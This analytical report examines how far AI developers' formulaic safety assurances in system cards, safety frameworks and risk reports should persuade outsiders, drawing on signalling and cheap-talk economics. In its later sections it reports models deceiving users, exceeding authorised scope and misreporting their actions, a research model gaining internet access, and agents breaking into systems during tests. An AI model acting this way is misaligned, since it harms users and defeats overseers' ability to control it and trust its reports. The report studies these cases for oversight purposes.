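# What formulaic safety assurances from AI developers tell outsiders

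## What developers publish and how to measure what a statement tells

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish documents about their safety, usually on the day of release. Near the front, the developer often states that the model does not reach a dangerous level of ability in some field, that the risk from the model is low, or that its safeguards are sufficient. In this report, an assurance is a developer's published statement that a model, or the risk from it, is acceptable.

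Many assurances are formulaic, meaning that the developer could reuse them for another model by changing only the name. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), about a model for writing software, contains the sentence "It does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement." OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), about a stronger model released eleven weeks later, contains the same sentence. It may well have been true both times, but that doesn't settle how much a reader learns from it.

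Outsiders such as customers, regulators, journalists and independent researchers must judge a model without access to the developer's internal evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, argues that public information rarely has the detail they need. Outsiders often cannot tell the exact conditions under which the developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They have to rely on the published statement and whatever they know about how the company comes to write such statements.

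### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers normally publish a system card, which some call a model card or model report, with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards surround it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for one model that Anthropic sells to the general public with strict safeguards and to vetted users with looser ones. The card is about 210 pages long, but the verdicts a journalist would quote fill a few lines of the executive summary. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

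Those verdicts are hard to understand without a second document, the safety framework. This is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it worries about, sets thresholds for them and states what it will do when a model crosses one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, usually described in a paragraph of prose and seldom defined by a test score. Twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the field. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first issued in September 2023. The ninth version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic calls the policy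 voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such frameworks.

Anthropic added the risk report in February 2026. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a risk report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, and some that only its staff use, as of a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. In each report, the company describes dangerous capabilities and safeguards together and tries to assess the overall level of risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report, and the public version is redacted.

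All three documents address the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the policy, Anthropic sets it at a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons, and a footnote suggests that these experts number in the hundreds. In the September card, the company places Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, citing among other things weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The risk report assesses how much danger remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, which focused on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated it "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Between risk reports, each new card records whether the new model changes the latest assessment.

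### The main forms of assurance

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a May 2026 position paper by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, is addressed to a large machine-learning conference. It defines a frontier safety claim as any published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable model, or about the mitigation of its risks to society, that is liable to inform governance, standards or purchasing. It separates descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). Normative claims include claims that a model is below a threshold, claims that safeguards are adequate, and claims about residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place.

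They also argue that there is less evidence when the stakes are higher. Outsiders can often rerun an ordinary benchmark but have almost no way to check a system card's conclusion about risk. The paper's grading of the evidence is partly a matter of judgement. Its distinction between description and verdict is also somewhat unclear, because three of its five sample safety claims are plain percentages, which by its own rule count as safety claims only when a developer uses them to support a decision. The scheme is still useful because it draws attention to how much judgement lies between a test result and the published sentence.

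Some published statements are almost purely descriptive and offer hardly any reassurance. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, for example, OpenAI reported a score of 90% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for the previous model. Readers would need to know what a 90% score implies before they could find it reassuring or alarming.

**Below the threshold.** On 18 November 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was therefore asserting that the model fell below a threshold OpenAI itself had set. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell how far below the threshold the model was or how confident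 OpenAI was. In this case the model was close to the threshold, and OpenAI was open about it, forecasting in the same paragraph that models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

It can be just as hard to tell from the wording of a determination alone how confident the developer is. When Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross" one of its thresholds, it added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason, it committed to publishing separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models.

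**Cannot rule out.** On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reached the threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model did. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs, and OpenAI regarded passing them as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The company therefore applied its safeguards for that level. Outsiders learn that OpenAI could no longer give a reassuring verdict and acted as if the model had High capability, but they don't learn whether it does.

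Anthropic uses a similar approach for known chemical and biological weapons, and the firmness of its wording varies within the September card. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "has" the capability. Later in the card, the company writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has treated recent models "conservatively" as though they do. The practical result is the same, but the summary would leave a reader with a stronger belief about the model than the body of the card supports.

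**Safeguards suffice.** OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, has the third form. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and stated that it had implemented safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Literally, this describes the safeguards' purpose, but most readers will take it as a result. They then need to know what level of risk counts as sufficient and who decided so, and the sentence includes neither. The surrounding text is more specific. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on the largest model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI could not have pasted those details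 into a card for another model, but outsiders still cannot tell from them how much harmful use gets through.

Overall risk ratings require the most judgement because they combine assessments of the model's abilities, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it. The summary table in the February risk report rates four threats but gives no probabilities. Two are rated "Very low but not negligible", one is "Very low", and the fourth, novel weapons, is an uncertain "low". A single rating for known chemical and biological weapons covers both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with lighter protections.

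A developer can also keep the same label when the risk rises, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. In its April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, reports "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". (Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.) Anthropic deserves some credit for including these comparisons, since outsiders could not have known about the increases without them.

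In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change. Anthropic explained, and repeated in the September card, that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain, although it thought its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The rating therefore reflects both Anthropic's estimate of the risk and its confidence in that estimate. Two months before the increase, Anthropic had corrected an error in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section.

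### The likelihood ratio

To ask how much a sentence tells, one can compare two probabilities. The first is the probability that the developer would publish the sentence if the model were safe, and the second is the probability that it would publish the same sentence if the model were not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(assurance, if safe) ÷ P(assurance, if unsafe)

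At a ratio of 1, the sentence gives the reader no information, since it was equally likely to appear whether the model was safe or unsafe. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the sentence should reassure. The reader multiplies the odds that the model is safe by the ratio, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The calculation requires a definite meaning for "unsafe". For a threshold claim, it can mean that the model has the capability that the developer denies.

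Suppose an outsider, before reading anything, thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be safe and 100 unsafe. Suppose also that a lax developer publishes the assurance for 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, while a strict developer publishes it for 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

| | Lax developer | Strict developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that get the assurance | 891 | 810 |
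| Unsafe models that get the assurance | 80 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.24 | 4.5 |
| Chance that a model with the assurance is unsafe | about 8.2% | about 2.4% |

For the lax developer, 80 of the 971 models with the assurance are unsafe, so the outsider's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe falls only from 10% to about 8.2%. For the strict developer, 20 of the 830 models with the assurance are unsafe, so the estimate falls to about 2.4%, even though the two assurances could be worded identically.

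Nearly all the difference comes from how often each developer would give the same assurance to an unsafe model. Even if the lax developer gave the assurance to every safe model, the outsider's estimate would still be about 8.2%. The downside of strictness is that more safe models go without the assurance, 90 under the strict developer compared with 9 under the lax one. OpenAI accepted a similar downside when it put extra safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex without being sure that the model needed them.

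Two people can agree on how much an assurance tells them and still disagree about the model because they started with different estimates. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 45% with the lax developer and 18% with the strict one.

When a developer repeats an assurance, multiplying by the ratio a second time is correct only if the second statement adds new evidence. Anthropic's "low" rating in the September card is largely carried forward from August. The company checked whether the new model weakened the August arguments, concluded that it did not do so significantly, and kept the rating. A reader who treated the two documents as independent findings would count most of the evidence twice.

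The rates for real developers are unknown. The most direct public evidence that a developer's ratio is above 1 is a case in which its verdict went the other way. In a recent case, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capability, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the model met the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections and confirmed the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026). Evidently OpenAI does not write "does not reach" about every model, which is real evidence in its favour but leaves the size of the ratio unknown. To estimate it, outsiders would have to count the models that crossed a threshold and got the reassuring sentence anyway, and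 they learn of those only if something later reveals them.

### Whether it is true and whether it should persuade

An assurance can be true and still give an outsider no reason to change their mind. If a company routinely prints "does not reach" in every model card, the statement is true as long as its models are weak. Readers should still ignore it, because the company would have printed the same thing about a dangerous model.

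An outsider can also reason well and end up further from the truth. In the example, this happens when an outsider becomes more confident in one of the 20 unsafe models that receive the strict developer's assurance. Outsiders can still use the assurance, but it leaves a 2.4% chance that a model is unsafe.

When people argue about a particular document, they often confuse whether its conclusion is true with how far its argument should move a reader. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that part with access to some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's objection is to the strength of the report's argument. It is not a finding that the risk is high,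 and the risk may be exactly as low as Anthropic thinks.

Outsiders seldom have the facts about a model that they need to determine whether a safety assurance is true. Whether the assurance should persuade them depends on what the developer would have published if the facts had been worse. They can learn some of this from old system cards, changelogs and superseded frameworks, which are often still online.

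## Why a self-interested speaker's words can still inform

A developer gains when outsiders believe its model is safe, whether or not the belief is correct. Economists have studied what listeners can learn from self-interested speakers since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and expert advisers in mind. They found that such a speaker can inform a listener through acts that would be too burdensome for a speaker with something to hide. Even words that take no effort and carry no penalty can convey some information if the two sides' interests overlap enough.

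### Signals that cost the worse type more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant is before hiring. Asking doesn't help, because every applicant would claim to be good. But applicants can acquire an education, which takes money, time and effort, and the employer can see it. Spence's central point is that education distinguishes applicants only if the less productive ones have to spend more money, time or effort to get it. If everyone had to spend the same, everyone would respond to the wages on offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree.

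In his numerical example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2, regardless of education. An amount y of education costs a Group I member y and a Group II member y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A Group I member chooses no education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which means y* must be above 1. A Group II member chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* must be below 2.

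So education separates the groups when 1 < y* < 2. If the employer asked for only 0.8, members of Group I would get it too, since they would end up with 1.2 instead of 1. If the employer asked for 2.5, neither group would get it.

The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let B be what the developer gains if outsiders believe its model is safe. An act then separates safe models from unsafe ones if

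cost of the act with a safe model < B < cost of the act with an unsafe model

Suppose B is $100 million and the act is inviting outside testers who may publish whatever they find. Hosting them costs $20 million in staff time and delay. A developer with an unsafe model also expects to lose $150 million when the testers publish, so its total cost is $170 million, and only a developer with a safe model would invite them. Suppose instead that the testers get only a week and would probably miss the problem, reducing the expected loss to $50 million. The total cost for the unsafe model falls to $70 million, so both developers would invite testers. Outsiders would then learn nothing from the invitation, though they may still learn something from what the testers find. A sentence in a system card costs almost nothing whether the model is safe or unsafe, leaving aside fines and lawsuits.

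Expense alone therefore isn't enough to make an assurance informative. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time to look for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and that search would have cost the same if the safeguards had been poor. Poor safeguards would have made a difference later, when OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the results.

An act can also be a good signal of one quality but a useless signal of another. Spence noted this about jobs, because the difficulty of acquiring a signal may depend on one kind of ability and not others. For example, a developer that lets outsiders test whether its model helps with cyberattacks tells them little about whether the model deceives its users.

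One part of Spence's account applies poorly to AI developers. His employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, and they correct their beliefs about what education indicates. Outsiders often never find out whether a model had the dangerous capability that its developer denied, so they can misread a developer's actions for years.

### How much free words can carry

Most assurances are closer to cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture covers the simplest version, which can be restated with a developer as the speaker.

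Let t be the true safety of a model, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows t. After reading the developer's message, the outsider chooses a level of trust, y. The outsider wants y to equal t, and its loss is (y − t)². The developer wants y to equal t + b, where b is its bias, which the outsider knows, and its loss is (y − t − b)². Both agree that a safer model deserves more trust, but they disagree by b about how much.

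Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions. If outsiders took reported numbers at face value, a developer with a bias of 0.1 and a model at 0.5 would report 0.6, and outsiders would soon start discounting the numbers. It is also always possible that the messages carry no information, an outcome economists call babbling. The outsider ignores every message and keeps its estimate at the average, 0.5, and the developer has no reason to vary what it prints.

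There can be something in between. Suppose that the developer uses only two words, "unsafe" for models below some cutoff c and "safe" for models above it. An outsider who reads "unsafe" settles on the middle of the lower range, c/2. One who reads "safe" settles on the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the developer to use the words as described, it must be indifferent between them when its model is exactly at the cutoff. Its ideal level of trust there, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

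c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, so "safe" covers 70% of all models. Outsiders respond to "unsafe" with a trust of 0.15 and to "safe" with 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.25 would like a trust of 0.35. Saying "safe" would produce 0.30 more trust than it wants, while saying "unsafe" produces only 0.20 less, so it admits out of self-interest that the model is unsafe.

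More words are possible when the bias is smaller. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, to offset the developer's constant temptation to claim the next range up. If the shortest range has length d, then N ranges have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N different messages can survive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Three messages require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible, leaving only babbling.

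| Developer's bias (b) | Most messages that can survive | Share of models that get the most reassuring one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a model counts as unsafe when t is below 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, the developer calls every safe model "safe", along with the two fifths of unsafe models whose t is between 0.3 and 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, meaning a safe model is 2.5 times as likely to be called "safe" as an unsafe one. With a bias of 0.2, the developer calls four fifths of unsafe models "safe" and the ratio drops to 1.25, about the same as for the lax developer in the earlier example. The unfavourable word is far more informative, because the developer never uses it for a safe model.

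On this account, we should expect an interested speaker to give coarse ratings, and asking for finer ones may not help much. Replacing "very low" with a probability would help outsiders only if they had some reason to think Anthropic had not shaded the number. The model also implies that the most reassuring label will cover the widest range of cases, so a reader who sees it should picture a case near the middle of that range. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 gave outsiders some information, because it showed that the company uses more than one of its labels. However, the labels may be coarse simply because Anthropic cannot measure the risk more precisely.

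Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people played speaker and listener, and less information got through when their interests diverged more. On average, players earned about what the theory predicts for its most informative outcome. But speakers consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts, perhaps because many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it. It is unclear how much of this extra candor remains in a sentence that a company's lawyers and managers have all edited.

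Theorists have also tried other assumptions, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises several of the results. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, speakers are worse off for lying or some listeners are credulous. Speakers then inflate their language, but listeners can still learn the whole truth if the scale has no upper limit. Olszewski's speaker wants to seem honest, and reveals everything if that wish is strong enough. In Morgan and Stocken's model, the listener is unsure how biased the speaker is. An unbiased speaker can then report low values exactly, but not high ones. For AI, that would mean a candid developer can convince outsiders of precise bad news about its model, while its good news stays vague because a biased developer would use the same words.

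The basic model has serious problems when applied to AI developers. It assumes that the developer knows how safe its AI system is, when often the developer is unsure or mistaken, and a sincere mistake produces the same sentence as a lie. It assumes a single listener, while a system card goes to customers, regulators, investors and rivals at once. Most importantly, it assumes that the developer does not want more trust than is warranted. A job applicant who tells an employer "I'm good" wants to be believed whether or not it is true, so the claim is uninformative. A developer that only wanted sales would be in the same position.

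Real developers are probably somewhere between the adviser and the applicant. If a hospital or a bank trusts a model too much and the model fails, the company that sold it bears some of the damage. The bias is therefore likely to be smaller for failures that customers would notice and trace to the model, such as an agent deleting files, than for harms to strangers, such as a biological attack that the model helped someone prepare. The developer might never learn of its part in those harms. Unfortunately, the formulaic assurances mostly concern harms to strangers.

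### Reputation and when it runs out

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model because his applicants enter the job market too rarely to build one. Instead, the cost of the signal makes it credible. The leading AI developers, by contrast, can build reputations, because there are few of them and the same readers see their assurances several times a year.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can demonstrate reliability only through conduct, and becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. Sobel also described when the partner benefits from exploiting the accumulated trust in a single deception.

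A simple calculation, cruder than Sobel's model, gives the main idea. Suppose that credibility is worth v to a developer at each future release, that it values each release at a fraction δ of the one before, and that outsiders would never believe it again after catching it in a lie. If they would catch a given lie with probability p, honesty pays as long as the gain from the lie, G, satisfies

G < p × δv ÷ (1 − δ)

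With v at 10 and δ at 0.9, future credibility is worth 90 to the developer. If a lie is certain to be exposed, the developer stays honest unless lying would gain it more than 90. If outsiders would catch only one lie in five, any gain above 18 is enough to make lying worthwhile. Reputation therefore works best at keeping developers honest about claims that outsiders can check soon, such as a benchmark score, and poorly for a claim that a model could not help anyone build a weapon. It also makes silence attractive, since leaving out a bad result is not a lie that outsiders can catch.

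High stakes can make a false assurance worth more to a company than its future credibility. The gain from a false assurance grows when a release is worth billions, or when a delay would let a rival take the lead. Future credibility is worth less if the company believes that the next year or two will decide its fate. Both conditions are most likely to hold for the most capable models, where a false assurance would also do the most harm.

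This affects how much weight an outsider should give a good record. An honest developer might publish ten accurate assurances about weak models, but so might an opportunistic one that wants to be believed later, when misleading people would gain it more. If both were certain to be accurate about the weak models, an outsider can't use the ten assurances to distinguish them. Statements that hurt the speaker are better evidence. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it accepted extra safeguards on a model it was about to sell, and an opportunist might have kept quiet.

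One remedy is to begin with small stakes. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analysed repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes and only the listener knows how far their interests conflict. They found that the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict is large. A customer can do something similar by giving a model harmless tasks before important ones. Society has less choice, because the stakes rise with each generation of models whether or not the developers have earned more trust.

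### Shelved, paused and restricted models

If assurances convey little and a clean record can mislead, outsiders may do better to look at what developers have given up. They usually learn more from this about the developer than about the safety of any model on sale. In the earlier example, a strict developer gave its assurance to 20% of unsafe models and a lax one to 80%. Suppose an outsider considers a company equally likely to be strict or lax, and each kind shelves whatever it won't vouch for. Suppose the company then shelves a model that was in fact unsafe. A strict company was four times as likely to do that, so the outsider's estimate that the company is strict rises from 50% to 80%. If the company next vouches for a model with a 10% prior chance of being unsafe, its assurance lowers that chance to about 3.7%. Without the earlier shelving, the assurance would have lowered it to about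 5.6%.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

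OpenAI gave up something of value when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so the company had plenty of new products to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) covers the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the loss was perhaps a month or two of sales of a somewhat better model.

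A less careful company might well have held the model back too. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so these were commercial defects as well as safety problems. But a company that cared only about revenue could have released the model with a warning or limited it to simpler tasks, so cancelling it outright suggests that OpenAI gave its internal tests some authority. The public admission is weaker evidence than the decision, because OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it that day. Overall, the cancellation is decent evidence that OpenAI sometimes lets a bad result stop a release, but it provides almost no direct evidence about GPT-6.2.

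OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days is a real delay for a company in a close race. But any company that found such a hole in its own systems would have had reason to stop and close it, if only to protect its secrets, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Outsiders could see that no GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in October, but they cannot see whether a training run has stopped or where the computing capacity went instead. To that extent they have only OpenAI's word, which it could have given whether or not it had paused.

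Anthropic probably loses some customers in security and biology by reserving Mythos for vetted users, because Fable's stricter safeguards obstruct their legitimate work. The loss is modest, however, since everyone else can still buy Fable. The safety reason for the restriction is plausible because an earlier model in the line, Mythos Preview, was the first that could automatically find severe software vulnerabilities in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

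A company might also restrict a product for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity, the higher price that exclusivity supports, or fear of being blamed for an attack. To distinguish these motives from caution about harm, an outsider would want to know whether Anthropic turns away well-paying customers it could easily serve. Without that information, the restriction is good evidence that Anthropic thinks the unrestricted model could do harm, but only slight evidence that it is more careful than a prudent competitor would be.

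In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model stronger than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Withholding it is the weakest signal of the four, despite looking like restraint, because a careless developer could easily have done the same, for instance if a better model was nearly ready to sell. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The company therefore keeps much of the benefit and denies it to its rivals. Anthropic says Model 2 is a noticeable improvement for these tasks but a smaller step than Mythos Preview was.

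Keeping a model inside the company also leaves some of the danger. One threat in the August report is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or with the organisation's decisions, and Anthropic is such an organisation. An unreleased model carried out one of the three cyberattacks that Anthropic's models committed during internal tests. Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's disclosure of this than from its decision not to release the model, because it could have said much less about a model that no customer had seen.

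### Whether warnings are advertising

Sceptics reply that a warning about a powerful model is also an advertisement for it. A developer that announces its model can find severe vulnerabilities by itself is also telling security companies that they need the model and investors that the developer is ahead. If such warnings attract customers and investors, admitting danger does the developer little harm or may even benefit it, and Spence's condition fails.

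The objection has force, but it doesn't justify dismissing everything that developers publish. If developers gain by seeming dangerous, then OpenAI gave up some publicity when it wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High capability in cybersecurity, which makes the statement more credible. Anyone who calls both warnings and denials self-serving needs to say who the audience is, because a capability that alarms a regulator may impress an investor. A developer may therefore have reason to exaggerate the capability to investors and understate it to regulators.

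The subject of the warning also matters. A warning about hacking skill could double as advertising, because someone might pay for that skill. Deceiving users and exceeding instructions are faults, and Gangwar's headline that GPT-6.1 Astra "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission" is bad publicity for a product meant to work unattended. Advertising is a poor explanation for that admission, especially since OpenAI then had no GPT-6.1 to sell. A wish to look responsible is a better explanation, though the company had to give up a release to get that benefit.

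Warnings that trigger obligations are also harder to dismiss than warnings that change nothing. When OpenAI treats a model as High, its own framework requires stronger safeguards, which cost money and annoy some paying users. But a developer does best with every audience by saying that its model is dangerously capable and its safeguards are sufficient, since the first claim appeals to investors and the second to regulators. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 makes both claims, as do many others now that the strongest models have crossed the thresholds. Such a card may be accurate, but a careless developer would want to publish it as much as a careful one. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to the claim about safeguards until they have seen evidence that would have been hard to produce if the safeguards were weak.

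## What a threshold commits the developer to

A statement that a model is below a threshold rules out only the ability the threshold describes. If the description is loose, a developer can honestly make the statement about models with very different abilities. Suppose one could rate a model's skill at helping with weapons from 0 to 100, and reasonable people could place a loosely worded threshold anywhere between 50 and 80. An outsider who reads "below the threshold" then knows only that the model is below 80, because a developer with something to gain can choose the most lenient reading. If the wording fixed the threshold at 50, the same statement would also rule out scores from 50 to 80.

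### What makes a threshold testable

Outsiders can check a threshold only if the developer has settled several things in advance. The developer has to specify an ability and the people the model would be helping, since instructions that make a novice dangerous may be useless to an expert. It also has to set a baseline for what those people could do without the model. Otherwise it can compare each new model with the last one and find only a small improvement every time. It then has to decide how to measure the ability and what result would count as crossing the threshold. Finally, it should state what it must do once a model crosses.

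Few thresholds contain a number. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies, describes one that xAI published in August 2025. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

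The number did not stop the first release, but outsiders could spot the conflict from published figures alone. The second release shows a weakness of numerical limits. A model at 49% lies about as often as one at 51%, and a developer that knows the limit can keep adjusting the model until its score falls just below.

### The biology thresholds

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly specific about what a model must be able to do and whom it must be able to help, but much less specific about how to measure this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to laboratory equipment.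 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates known weapons from novel ones.

| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Standing in for the rare specialists that a new weapon requires |
| People helped | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with, for example, a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
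| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Measurement | Tests with preset warning levels, then judgement | None fixed in advance | None fixed in advance |
| Result that counts as crossing | None fixed | None fixed | None fixed |
| Consequence | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Keep or improve the present protections | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |

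OpenAI's wording suggests an experiment in which researchers could give one group of novices the tools available in 2021 and another group the same tools plus the model, then compare how many succeed at a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. Suppose 5% succeed without the model and 8% with it. The model has raised the success rate by three percentage points, or 60% in relative terms, but the framework gives no criterion for deciding whether that increase is "meaningful".

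OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning levels. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. This discretion doesn't always favour the company. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the typical expert on one biology test and above on another, and OpenAI treated it as High despite the mixed results. A rigid pass mark on a poor test could easily lead to worse decisions. Still, an outsider who had every score could not work out the verdict from them.

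Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and that people may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment. An outsider therefore has to judge an argument, as METR did with the February risk report, rather than compare a score with a limit.

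The consequence of reaching a threshold can also change while the threshold's description stays the same. At Critical, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Its top biology tier, Tier 3, has the same wording as Critical, but its passage on safeguards promises only "appropriate" ones that keep risk acceptable. "Below Critical" and "below Tier 3" would therefore mean the same thing about a model's abilities, but outsiders could conclude only from "below Critical" that OpenAI would otherwise have had to halt development.

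Even the firmer document lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than that company, and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

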